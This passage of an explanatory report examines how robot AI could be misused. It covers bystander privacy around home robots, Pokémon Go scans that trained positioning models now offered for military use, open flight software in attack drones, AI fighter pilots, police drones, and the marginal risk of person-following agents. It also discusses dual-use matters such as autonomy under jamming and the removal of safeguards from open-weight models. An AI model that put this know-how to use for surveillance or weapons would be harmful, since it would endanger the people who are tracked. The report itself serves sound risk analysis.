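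Tau says it knows no other way to build an autonomous cleaner than to learn from real work in real homes. The reality gap partly supports this, because companies with poor simulators have a reason to film their customers. However, the robot that searched six unfamiliar homes succeeded with a detector trained on public photographs. It only had to find furniture, which is easier than wiping a kitchen counter, but its success suggests that a company could need less footage than Tau collects.

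1X, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, uses data from household tasks to improve its robots but lets owners opt out, and says it neither sells the data nor builds profiles from it, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

### People who never accepted the terms

Opt-outs are offered to a robot's owner or customer, not to guests. Matic Robots promises to process everything locally, but its policy defines "you" as the account owner, so even a maker that collects very little addresses its promises to one member of the household. Tau's customers can declare a room off limits before a visit and ask for deletion afterwards. A dinner guest has no booking through which to do either, and may never learn that the robot's footage has become training data. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy-sensitive data flowing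 from whole fleets of robots into shared models, so a guest's image may help train robots in thousands of other homes.

Bystanders also tend to misjudge what a robot can sense. Shome and colleagues cite a 2012 study of older adults as evidence that people are more comfortable around robots than around cameras, and more willing to expose themselves to robots. They also cite studies from 2011 and 2020 as evidence that people misunderstand how much information robots can gather. The 2020 study was only a pilot, and all three predate home humanoids and concern older adults and users rather than strangers in the street. Strangers probably misunderstand robots at least as often, since they have had no chance to read the manual, but these studies can't confirm that.

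A robot has to watch people to stay out of their way or, as Shome and colleagues put it, "a robot that avoids you is also tracking you". People can miss this, partly because someone who sees a robot step aside may conclude that it isn't watching them.

Even a well-informed bystander has trouble avoiding being recorded by a robot. A shop can put a sign at the edge of the area its security camera covers so that people can walk round it, but the area a robot records has no fixed edge. Anyone close enough to read a label on the robot has probably already been recorded, and in a narrow corridor or a friend's kitchen there may be nowhere else to go. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots could also infer the preferences of people who have not given informed consent. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* warns that existing privacy measures may not be enough for robots that can identify people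 in public places.

Some features deliberately single out bystanders. An owner can set Astro to report an "unrecognized person" and, with a paid subscription, to go and investigate. This is useful against burglars, but the robot may also flag a babysitter or a new partner, and it has to examine everyone it meets to decide who to flag.

Asking every bystander for permission would not fully solve the problem. If a guest refuses, the robot has to recognize them on its next visit. To do that from its camera images, it would need a stored record of the guest's face or build, which Tau promises not to keep. The guest could wear a visible marker that signals the robot to blur them, which researchers have tried with cameras, but then the person who never wanted to be recorded has to take steps to prevent it.

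## Has game and simulation technology already reached police and armed forces?

Armed forces already fly aircraft with controllers trained in simulators, and soldiers use robotics software that civilians wrote. One company used scans by Pokémon Go players to train its positioning models and now sells to the military. But there is no proof in any of these cases that anyone put an agent trained in a game or civilian simulator into a weapon or police drone.

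| Case | What the evidence documents | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Go scans and the defence contractor Vantor | Players' scans trained Niantic Spatial's models | Whether the model for military use descends from those models |
| Open-source robotics software in war | Armed forces and armed groups reuse the same software | How soon they will reuse trained robot policies too |
| AI pilots in American and Swedish fighter aircraft | Developers used the same training method | Whether any civilian agent contributed |
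| Self-driving infantry vehicles and US police drones | Similar technology is in use or on order | How the vendors trained it |

### From Pokémon Go to a positioning system

Pokémon Go, a phone game launched in 2016, sends players to real places to catch virtual creatures. From 2021, it also rewarded players for filming landmarks from all sides. Filming was optional, and Niantic, the developer, asked separately for permission to keep the footage, according to the drone news site DroneXL, which draws on reports in the Dutch newspapers Trouw and Volkskrant. PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones* reports that the terms gave Niantic a perpetual licence that it could transfer to other companies.

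Brachmann and Prisacariu (2024), in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence*, report 10 million scanned locations. Users of Niantic's games and scanning app were adding about a million new scans a week, each with hundreds of images. People who played without scanning contributed nothing to the models.

Press reports disagree about the size of the collection. *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (NL Times, 2026) gives nearly 30 billion scans, while *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) gives 30 billion images. The second figure must be right, because collecting 30 billion scans at a million a week would take almost 600 years. Thirty billion images are roughly 100 million scans.

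Niantic used them to build a visual positioning system, which works out where a camera is and which way it points by comparing its picture with a model of the place. Some of the models are ordinary 3D maps. Others are small neural networks, one or more for each location. In ACE, a method that Niantic's researchers published in 2023, the network looks at each small patch of a photograph and predicts which point in the real place it shows. Software then finds the camera position that fits those predictions best:

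```
(R, t) = argmin  Σ_i ‖ p_i − project(R · X_i + t) ‖
```

Here *p_i* is where patch *i* appears in the photograph, and *X_i* is the 3D point that the network predicts for it. The rotation *R* and shift *t* convert map coordinates into the camera's own, and "project" computes where the converted point would appear in the photograph. The software discards predictions that are clearly wrong, then adjusts *R* and *t* to make the computed positions match the actual ones as closely as possible. The resulting *R* and *t* give the camera's direction and its location, which is accurate to within centimetres in a well-scanned place.

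By late 2024, Niantic had trained more than 50 million of these networks, with 150 trillion parameters in total, or about three million each. Each network compresses thousands of images into its parameters, so the system can recognise a public square without storing any photographs of it.

A local network performs poorly on views missing from its training data. Brachmann and Prisacariu give the example of someone standing behind a church that players have filmed only from the front. They propose a single Large Geospatial Model trained on all the locations together. It could use data from thousands of other churches to estimate what the back of this one looks like.

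The general model matters more for military use than the local maps do. Maps built from Pokémon Go players' scans would rarely cover a battlefield, because few people play there. But a model can learn from well-filmed cities how to interpret worse images from elsewhere. Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, described this strategy to Gioino, calling player data "very high-quality ground training data" for use with poorer datasets. The scans could therefore improve positioning in a town that no player has visited.

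The first robots to use the system were civilian. Gioino reports that it is going into Coco Robotics' fleet of roughly 1,000 delivery robots, which operates in cities including Los Angeles and Helsinki, although Coco's chief executive described the collaboration as very early. In 2025, the Saudi-owned company Scopely bought Niantic's games for $3.5 billion, and the scans and mapping technology stayed with a separate company, Niantic Spatial.

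### The partnership with Vantor

On 16 December 2025, Vantor and Niantic Spatial announced that they would combine their positioning systems (Vantor, 2025). Vantor, known until that October as Maxar Intelligence, supplies satellite imagery and mapping software to US intelligence and defence customers. One contract with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is worth $70 million, according to DroneXL. The companies want drones, vehicles and people on foot to know where they are when an enemy jams or fakes GPS signals.

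Vantor's Raptor software compares a drone's camera images with 3D terrain that the company built from more than two decades of satellite images. Niantic Spatial's system compares camera images taken on the ground with its own model. According to Niantic Spatial's announcement, both systems use the same coordinates, so a drone operator and someone on the ground can refer to the same spot without GPS.

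In the announced design, the drone navigates with Vantor's satellite data, while the technology that learned from players' scans serves vehicles and people on the ground. Headlines about Pokémon Go and military drones blur this division. It makes sense because a video of a fountain taken at eye level looks much more like what a soldier sees than what a high-flying drone sees. But the division isn't strict. A drone flying low between buildings has nearly the same view as a pedestrian, and Niantic Spatial's *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations* also offers positioning for unmanned aircraft.

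Niantic Spatial itself states the military purpose. Its *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026), by product director Tory Smith, lists devices that soldiers carry among the intended uses. Smith reports that in early tests the method reduced positioning error by up to 70%, to about 1.5 metres in many situations. The two figures probably describe the same result, since Smith puts the usual error of GPS at about five metres, and 70% less than that is 1.5 metres. The company does not say where it ran the tests or how many trials it conducted. Smith also acknowledges that the method has difficulty under dense trees, in deserts, at sea, and inside buildings for which it has no reference images.

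A positioning system locates only the camera, so a robot would still need the tracking skills described earlier to follow someone. Combining the two would be more useful than either alone, because a robot whose position is known can convert a sighting of a person into a point on a map and pass it on.

*The Large Geospatial Model Powering Embodied AI at Scale* (Hayden, 2026) describes Niantic Spatial's larger plans for the map, in which robots, drones and glasses would also continually add what they film to a shared 3D model. A robot entering an area would start with what earlier machines had recorded there, and the model would detect changes and eventually compute what can be seen from a given position. Hayden presents much of this as future work. If it succeeds, the company will have to decide whether to use footage from a civilian customer's robot to improve a model that a military customer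 uses. It already faces the same choice with players' scans.

Niantic Spatial is trying to sell to the US Army directly. On 8 June 2026, it announced that its positioning system had become "award-ready" in an Army collection of reviewed products (Niantic Spatial, 2026). That status makes a purchase easier but is not a contract. Vantor has an Army contract worth up to $217 million for 3D terrain used in training simulations. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* finds no public evidence that game scans will be part of the contract.

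### What the companies deny

In June 2026, Trouw connected the players' scans to the Vantor partnership, and the story spread widely. Vantor told the newspaper that it would not use Pokémon Go data. It would not say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans, according to NL Times and DroneXL. Kotaku reports a stronger denial from Vantor, that nobody used the game's data to create the model, but the other two accounts don't support that version.

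Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that its agreement with Vantor was still at a very early stage and did not include sharing the scans. It added that Pokémon Go no longer supplies it with data, because scanning in the game ended as part of the move to Scopely. In the same statement, the company acknowledged that ground scans were "one component" in training its models. It had previously told Trouw, when asked about Coco's delivery robots, that the scans trained an "early version".

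These statements are compatible, because a company can withhold its data and still supply a model trained on it. Niantic Spatial stresses that its models are a product of the scans, not a copy of them. That addresses the privacy concern that Vantor might look through players' videos, but not a player's objection to helping an army, since the help would come through the model.

Two connections are therefore well documented. Niantic Spatial admits that players' scans trained its models, and the partners announced that its positioning system would be the ground half of their product. But neither company has confirmed or ruled out that the version going into the product descends from one trained on the scans. Schenck (2026), in *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?*, likewise notes that nothing directly connects Vantor's system to player data.

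Even so, the joint system probably uses a model derived partly from player scans. In the partnership announcement, McClendon credited the Large Geospatial Model with letting the system perceive its surroundings, and Niantic had said in 2024 that player scans were helping to build that model. To avoid any link to the scans, Niantic Spatial would have had to train a new model without data that McClendon considers some of its best. It could have done so, but then it would have had an obvious reason to tell journalists when they asked.

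It is unclear how much the scans contributed. Jeroen van den Hoven, who teaches ethics and technology at TU Delft, told Trouw that the system would not have developed so quickly without them, but acknowledged that the players' contribution to military uses might be minimal. Niantic Spatial told Gioino that no single source defines the model, which is increasingly trained on data from the company's business customers. Armies can also build camera navigation without gamers' scans. DroneXL reports that the Ukrainian company FirePoint went through seven generations of navigation systems in about three years, ending with one that uses a cheap night camera to match the ground below to stored terrain data.

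Players had agreed to the terms, but few of them can have foreseen this use. Floris De Hingh, a Dutch player since the game's first day, told Trouw that he thought he was just playing a game. Niantic Spatial describes the scans as showing public places such as statues and fountains, but De Hingh had scanned the inside of his flat. One player's example is weak evidence about the collection as a whole.

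### Why a model's past is hard to check

During training, each example changes the model's parameters slightly:

```
θ_new = θ_old − η · g(θ_old, x)
```

In this formula, θ stands for all the parameters, *x* is a training example, such as an image from a scan, and *g* is the direction in which the model's error on that example would rise fastest. The small number η sets the size of the step. Because *g* depends on θ_old, it also depends on every earlier example. After millions of steps, nobody can identify the parameters that came from one scan and remove them. For the same reason, Tau Robotics cannot remove a cleaning visit from a model it has trained.

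Deleting the original videos does not change the model's parameters. Further training on other data changes them, but it starts from a model that the scans helped to shape. An engineer can also use the old model to label new pictures, then train a second model on those labels. This can pass on the scans' influence even though the second model does not reuse the old parameters and its training files contain no game data.

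The only dependable remedy is to retrain from scratch without the scans or anything derived from them. An outsider would need the company's training records to verify this, and some assurance that the records were complete.

Tests on the finished model can give partial evidence of what it was trained on. Suppose an examiner had De Hingh's scan of his flat and a new photograph of the same room. If the model could place the photograph to within centimetres, it would almost certainly have learned from his scan, because hardly anyone else could have supplied pictures of that room. A failure would show very little, because the company might have dropped that scan or the model might have retained only general patterns in how rooms look. Public landmarks are even harder to test, because the model could have learned the same facade from tourists' photographs.

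An outsider can't check Vantor's denial from the model alone, but Niantic Spatial presumably knows which of its models it trained from which others, and an independent auditor with access to its records could give a fairly confident answer. DroneXL's conclusion that the denial is unfalsifiable is therefore a little too strong. The public does not yet have an audit or a direct reply.

### Civilian software in weapons

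Other transfers are much better documented because developers reused open-source software under its own name. Righetti and Boulanin give several examples, including ROS, a collection of software that lets a robot's cameras, planners and motors exchange data. ROS began as a civilian project and now has a military branch, ROS-M, for developing autonomous systems.

Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, open-source flight-control software for small multi-rotor aircraft, in drones that explode on impact. Betaflight reads the motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the speed of each motor to keep the drone stable and make it turn and tilt as the pilot commands. In an ordinary piloted attack drone, a person steers by video and chooses the target. The software works the same way whether the pilot is racing through gates or flying at a vehicle, so the manufacturers need to change very little.

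Non-state armed groups have reused civilian products in a similar way for almost a decade. Righetti and Boulanin describe how groups such as the Islamic State combined commercial drones with QGround, open-source software for planning and controlling flights, to carry out attacks and get around no-fly zones. A drone maker can program its app to block flights near an airport or a battlefield, but this doesn't stop someone who controls the drone with different software.

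These cases are strong evidence that armed users adopt open robotics software once it is mature and cheap. They are weaker evidence about trained agents, because engineers wrote Betaflight's control rules by hand rather than training them in a simulator. The closest parallel among Righetti and Boulanin's examples is Llama, Meta's family of openly released language models, which both the American and Chinese militaries have reportedly used. Llama processes text and does not control machines, but its use shows that armed forces will build on a civilian model when they can download its weights.

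Righetti and Boulanin expect the same to happen with robot models. As these models become able to control many kinds of machines with many kinds of sensors, misusing them requires less engineering. Betaflight's users still needed a pilot, but a general model that could navigate and recognise a target would do much of the pilot's work as well. Righetti and Boulanin also recommend that roboticists systematically record real cases of military use and misuse. Such a record would make it easier to see whether this is happening, because knowledge of these cases now depends largely on journalists.

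### AI pilots that learned in simulators

Military developers also train their own agents in simulation. The best-known programme is Air Combat Evolution, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It began with a contest between simulated aircraft in August 2020. A small company, Heron Systems, had trained an agent to dogfight using reinforcement learning, and it beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, an advantage no real pilot has.

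In December 2022, AI agents began flying the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing, over California. In September 2023, one of them fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that safety pilots had been in the X-62A throughout but had not had to take over during the dogfights. It did not say who won. Over 21 test flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The work thus followed much the same cycle of training, test flights and corrections as the racing drone Swift, though an error would have been far more serious because the X-62A had two people on board.

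Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German defence company Helsing, flew a Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. It flew three tests of combat beyond visual range, in which pilots manoeuvre for a good missile shot against an aircraft they can't see. Centaur controlled the Gripen's movements and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire, and the pilot could take back control. In the last test, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

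These flights are evidence that reinforcement learning in simulation can produce a controller for a fighter aircraft. The developers trained the controllers for combat from the start, using simulators of the aircraft they meant to fly, so the flights don't show that anyone diverted a civilian agent. Restricting the release of a game-playing agent such as SIMA 2 would not have prevented either project.

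The flights also provide little evidence about whether an agent could follow a person through a town. In combat beyond visual range, radar and other instruments measure an aircraft's position and speed, so the agent doesn't have to interpret colour images. The sky also has few obstacles and no crowds. Putting a model trained on gameplay, like those General Intuition is beginning to offer, into a military or police drone would be much closer to direct transfer.

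The US Army is buying self-driving software for ground vehicles that companies have already developed for sale. In August 2025, it signed agreements worth about $15.5 million in total with Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Each company was to fit its software to the Army's existing infantry vehicles and deliver prototypes for soldiers to try in May 2026. The agreements are evidence that similar technology exists and that the Army is willing to buy it. Establishing a transfer from simulation would require evidence of how the companies trained their software.

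### Police drones in the United States

Police forces have become large users of partly autonomous drones. In 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, began sending a drone to emergency calls ahead of officers, an arrangement known as "drone as first responder". US rules normally require a pilot to keep a drone in sight, so a department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly one across town from a control room. By February 2026, more than 1,000 agencies had waivers.

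That figure counts permissions, so it doesn't measure how often departments fly their drones or how many people the drones film. A department with a waiver may fly dozens of times a day or hardly ever.

The newer drones are kept in a weatherproof dock on a roof. After a call, the drone can take off, fly to the address, avoid obstacles on the way, and return to recharge without anyone working the controls. Some models can also track a person or vehicle the operator selects. The operator still decides which calls the drone responds to and usually directs the camera when it arrives.

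Police argue that a drone often arrives within a few minutes, well before a patrol car. Officers can then see whether a man reported to have a gun is holding one, and they may approach him differently if he isn't. Sometimes the video shows that no officer needs to come. A drone can also look for a missing child, or keep a fleeing driver in view so officers don't have to chase the car at high speed.

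These advantages are real, and the first could save lives, but a short arrival time does not prove a better outcome. A fair comparison would need similar calls with and without a drone, but departments tend to send drones to the calls where they are most likely to help.

The waivers are only indirect evidence that skills trained in simulation have transferred to police drones. A waiver records that an agency may fly, not how a vendor trained the software that steers the drone or follows a suspect. Engineers can build obstacle avoidance and tracking from real flight recordings and hand-written rules, as well as from simulation. The police programmes do show demand and a route to deployment. An agency that already has docks, trained operators and permission to fly could receive a more capable tracking agent as a software update.

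## How much would such an agent add to what a misuser can already do?

A person-following agent released today would probably add little to what a stalker or a state can already do. A stalker has cheaper ways to find out where someone is, and a state can train its own agents. The agent could add more for a criminal or armed group that owns drones but lacks pilots and engineers. These are judgements, because no published experiment has compared how well people can follow someone with and without such an agent.

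### Harm with the agent and without it

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea to AI models, asking how far a model's release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A simple way to write it is:

```
expected harm  =  number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success
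marginal risk  =  expected harm with the agent − expected harm without it
```

An agent could do most of its harm by attracting new users, which a test of success rates would miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to follow someone with a drone, and 30% succeed. An agent that raises the success rate to 40% adds 100 successful pursuits. If it also makes following so easy that 2,000 people try, it adds 500 instead of 100.

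The answer also depends on what the agent is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes a six-step method for judging the marginal risk of openly released models. An assessor names the threat and the attacker's resources, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of extra risk, considers how defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. The assessor can compare a release with the world as it is or with a more restricted release of the same model. The choice of comparison matters most for states. Person-following agents might be very useful to an army even if any one public release adds almost nothing, because the army could get an agent some other way.

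### Reasons to expect a small effect

Most stalkers operate without robots. A national survey that the Office on Violence Against Women (2022) sent to the US Congress estimates that 3.4 million US residents aged 16 or over were stalked in 2019. About 1.3 million said the stalker had followed or watched them, and almost 400,000 said the stalker had tracked them with an electronic device or app. Two-thirds of the victims knew their stalker, who would often have known their address and routine. The survey did not ask about drones.

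A drone is a poor substitute for a hidden tracker. People can hear it, and its battery usually lasts well under an hour, whereas a tracker can report a car's position for weeks. Unlike a tracker, a drone can take pictures, but an ordinary consumer model can already do that while following someone across open ground. A new agent would therefore help a stalker mainly in streets with obstructions and other people, where current agents are unreliable.

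Hardware limits every kind of user. dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog* lists the Unitree Go2, the robot dog in several of the tracking tests described earlier, at $16,900. Drones can be far cheaper. Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, describes connecting Anthropic's Claude model to a Tello, the small drone that Park and colleagues flew. But the Tello has no obstacle sensors, and Gorpynich notes that drones in general must react within milliseconds and that carrying a computer shortens their flight. Perlo and colleagues observe that developers are only slowly pairing new robot models with hardware good enough to use them.

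Somebody also has to get the model working on the machine. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on the safety of physical AI, write that VLAs still need adapting to each task and robot body. They cite benchmarks on which models trained on large and varied robot datasets failed at unfamiliar handling tasks.

States can pay for that work, and some have trained agents for their own aircraft, but reliable autonomy has been hard to achieve. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* reports that American military drones still need significant involvement from pilots. If the Pentagon's contractors have not solved this problem, a civilian model from the internet is unlikely to solve it. For surveillance, a police force with a network of fixed cameras can already reconstruct much of a person's route through a city without a mobile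 robot.

### Reasons to expect a large effect

The best figures on the value of autonomy come from the war in Ukraine. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, drones that navigate by themselves can often achieve an objective with one or two aircraft per target instead of eight or nine. If that ratio held for an armed group with 18 drones, it could attack at least nine targets instead of two. These figures are for navigation software on military drones, not agents trained in games, so they show how much autonomy can help but not where a group would get it. However, Ukrainian engineers use open-source vision software to save time and money, which weakens the argument that states gain nothing from open releases.

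Autonomy helps most where an opponent jams radio signals, because an agent that runs on the drone doesn't need a link to a pilot. The most capable general models are too large to run on a drone, and GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* estimates that it will take at least one to three years before equally capable systems fit on most drones. Until then, a drone must either use a model on a distant computer, over a link that an enemy can jam, or carry a smaller model with narrower abilities. GovAI also finds that general models are still slower and less capable than human drone operators.

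This delay protects less against surveillance than against autonomous warfare. Following one person is a narrow task, and a small model like the one Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained on consumer graphics cards may be enough for it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person who removes a model's safeguards can pass the altered version to many others. A misuser then needs only enough skill to install it. They find some reassurance in the computing power needed to run and retrain the largest open models, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced users. That reassurance doesn't extend to a small person-following model, but its use is limited because each copy in use needs its own drone.

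More general models also reduce the engineering needed for each new robot. Alt and colleagues give the example of π0.5, the model that one team turned into a drone tracker. It can work in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. In one stage of its training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources such as other robots and pictures from the web. AI can also write the surrounding software. For *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had an AI model write all the code for a drone's control station, including mission planning, and then flew a real drone with it. The flight shows that AI can do this work, but without a comparison group Burke could not measure how much time it saves.

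The balance differs by user:

| User | Already available | What an open agent could add | Likely marginal risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker | Following in person, trackers, social media, consumer drones | Pictures without piloting, and less need to be nearby | Small |
| Criminal or armed group | Piloted drones and open flight software | More flights per pilot, and flights despite jamming | Largest of the three, if the agent is reliable |
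| State | Its own agents, pilots and camera networks | Lower development costs | Small for any one release |

The first row could change soonest. The man in South Tyrol had to fly the drone from near his former partner's home, where police found him, but a drone that needed no pilot could let someone do the same without being nearby.

### Openness helps people with few resources

Righetti and Boulanin argue that open publications, software and hardware lower the barriers to building robots for everyone, including armed groups. They also argue that general robot models are becoming "misuse-ready" because they need less adapting. But they warn that closing research indiscriminately would do great damage too.

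Any motivated person or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and parts anyone can buy. Righetti and Boulanin contrast robotics with nuclear and biological weapons, which only a few well-resourced actors can produce.

The same low barriers also produce the benefits of openness. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments, find faults and build on working systems instead of starting again. For example, because OpenTrackVLA is open source, another team was able to test it and found a success rate well below the one its developers had reported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can run an open model on their own devices and keep sensitive data there. A robot with a camera could then keep pictures of bystanders off a company's servers. A volunteer rescue team could also adapt an open model to its own drones and terrain without paying for a commercial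 system.

Open research therefore makes the most difference to people who could not have built the system themselves, including university laboratories, small rescue services and armed groups. A general closure would hurt many of the people it was meant to protect but barely affect the best-equipped misusers, because states lose least when research closes.

### How Righetti and Boulanin assess a release

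Their method starts by assessing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Likelihood depends on the type of research, its maturity and how it is released. Research on robot swarms offers more opportunities for misuse than research on surgical robots, and a tested software package takes less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper. A public code repository reaches more people than a paywalled paper, but even experts may struggle to reuse undocumented code.

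Righetti and Boulanin assess severity by asking who or what the misuse would affect, whether the harm would be a single local event or recur on a large scale, and whether the misuse would cause it directly or through later effects.

Suppose a university lab has trained a model that lets common consumer drones follow a person described in words, and is considering publishing the weights with clear instructions. The threat is that someone uses a drone to follow a person without their consent.

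The likelihood of misuse is already medium without publication, because consumer drones have follow modes and other open trackers exist. Publication raises it to high, because the model is mature, well documented and suited to cheap hardware. Severity is medium in both cases. Being watched is a direct harm, and an assault could follow, but each flight affects few people in one place. Someone who has been stalked might well rate the severity as high. Righetti and Boulanin accept that such judgements are partly subjective and recommend involving people with different views.

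In their matrix, the score is likelihood multiplied by severity:

| Likelihood | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium (2) | 2, low risk | **4, medium risk (unpublished)** | 6, high risk |
| High (3) | 3, medium risk | **6, high risk (published)** | 9, high risk |

The laboratory can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, mitigate it through a more limited release or other safeguards, or transfer it by alerting others, such as a government. It should also weigh the risk against the benefits, which the score doesn't include.

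### What the score hides

The paper's matrix labels a score of 6 high risk, but the caption includes 6 in both the medium band (4–6) and the high band (6–9). The label matters because the laboratory is expected to reduce a medium risk, but to reduce a high one drastically or avoid it altogether. The matrix also labels a score of 3 medium, while the caption labels it low. Bands of 1–2, 3–4 and 6–9 would match every cell in the matrix.

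A deeper problem is that the numbers are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring the differences between them. Better bands would not fix this. The laboratory can't subtract 4 from 6 and conclude that publication adds two units of risk. If "medium" likelihood means 10 to 99 cases a year and "high" means 100 or more, a release that raised the number of cases from 99 to 100 would move the score from 4 to 6, while one that raised it from 100 to 1,000 would leave the score at 6.

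When ordinal scores are multiplied, which risk ranks higher can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. In the matrix, a threat with medium likelihood and medium severity scores 4 (2 × 2), and an unlikely but severe one scores 3 (1 × 3). If the top level were numbered 5 instead of 3, the unlikely but severe threat would score 5 and rank higher.

Comparing the two cases still has some value, because an assessor who scored only the published model would blame the laboratory for the whole 6, including the risk that consumer drones already pose. But the comparison can hide how risk accumulates across many laboratories. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63%, yet every laboratory can truthfully call its own contribution small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. It also stresses that nobody can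 recall published weights, so a laboratory that scores its model's risk too low can't correct the mistake afterwards.

### Hijacked robots as an alternative

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, judge that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts. They think existing security practices could manage those risks if people applied them properly. They worry most that an attacker could take control of robots that other people have bought, with the help of AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

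The resulting threats can be sorted by attacker. An individual could use hijacked drones to stalk or extort someone with less risk of being injured or identified, and at worst could cause mass casualties. Organised groups could commit repeated assaults or run a terror campaign, and hostile states could threaten leaders' families or attack infrastructure on a large scale.

A misuser who hijacked robots would not have to buy them, and the cost of hardware is one of the strongest reasons to expect the agent to add little. Outsiders have already taken over commercial robots, so part of this threat exists without such advanced AI. Vermeer and colleagues exclude robots that a state builds for its own wars. They also give no probabilities, so their paper is more useful as a list of possibilities than as an estimate of risk.

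Perlo and colleagues fear that people could hijack robots, or that insiders at a company or government could use the robots' data against dissenters. Neither requires downloading a person-following agent. For a misuser who can break into a fleet of robots, or already runs one, the number of robots in homes and streets may matter more than which models are open.

### The closest experiment so far

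Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) comes closest to measuring how much such an agent would add. That August, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees who were not robotics experts into two teams and asked them to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361.

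Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The unaided team was faster at some other tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot. The organisers also gave that team a hint after it got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. But all the participants used Claude daily in their normal work, so losing it may have slowed the unaided team more than it would slow other people. With only two teams, differences between the participants could also explain part of the result.

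In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the four shared programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. It finished in 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average. It still couldn't get the robot to bring the ball back, although a researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to do so.

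These experiments suggest that integration is quickly becoming a weaker barrier. They are weaker evidence about following people, because the target was a beach ball rather than a moving person, and Claude is a general language model, not a policy trained in simulation. They also complicate the question of marginal risk. An AI assistant could help a misuser install a published tracking model or build a tracker without one. Total risk would then rise, while the share due to any particular release might fall.

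### The missing experiment

A better study would measure uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in people's ability or performance due to AI access. Researchers would recruit adults with no robotics experience and give each a consumer drone with its usual follow mode. A random half would also get the downloadable agent. Within each half, a random selection would get an AI coding assistant, so the researchers could separate the agent's effect from the assistant's.

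Each participant would try to keep a consenting actor in view on a private test site with walls, side streets and other people in similar clothes. The researchers would record how long the participant took to get started, how much of the time the actor stayed in view, whether the actor noticed the drone, and how many actors one participant could follow at once. They would block the radio link in some trials. If the agent raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, a study would need about 90 people with the agent and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

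There are precedents for measuring this in other fields. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes hands-on work by non-experts. A cheaper first step would resemble *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which OpenAI compared its planned open release with models that people could already use, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. A robotics laboratory could run its new tracker and existing open ones through the same tests. If the new one did no better, publishing it would add little capability, though it might still be easier to use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the extra risk of open models over closed ones as unresolved in the wider field too.

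Neither kind of test would show how many people would start following someone because of a release. Measuring that would require records of real cases from before and after the release, and most cases would not be in police files, since only 29% of stalking victims in the 2019 survey had reported it to the police.

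## What can developers do to prevent misuse, and does it work?

Developers can restrict who gets a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, build limits into the robot, and review their own research and customers. These safeguards work best against people who still depend on the developer, such as those who use a model on a company's servers, but do little against anyone who downloads a tracker or trains one. Refusals are also limited because a rescuer and a stalker can give the same instruction.

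### Limiting who gets the model

Righetti and Boulanin list several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A laboratory can, for example, leave out sensitive details, release a weaker version, release components in stages, or give access only to people it has checked.

As a precaution, Google DeepMind offered SIMA 2, its game-playing agent, as a research preview to a small group of academics and game developers. This keeps the agent away from stalkers and armed groups. But SIMA 2 only plays games, so the preview is not evidence that restricted access has prevented any misuse.

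The company was more open with Gemini Robotics 2, a family of three models it announced in July 2026. Only early-access partners can use the two models that output robot movements, according to Parada. Any developer can use the third, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which runs on Google's servers, processes video, plans a task and passes the steps to other software.

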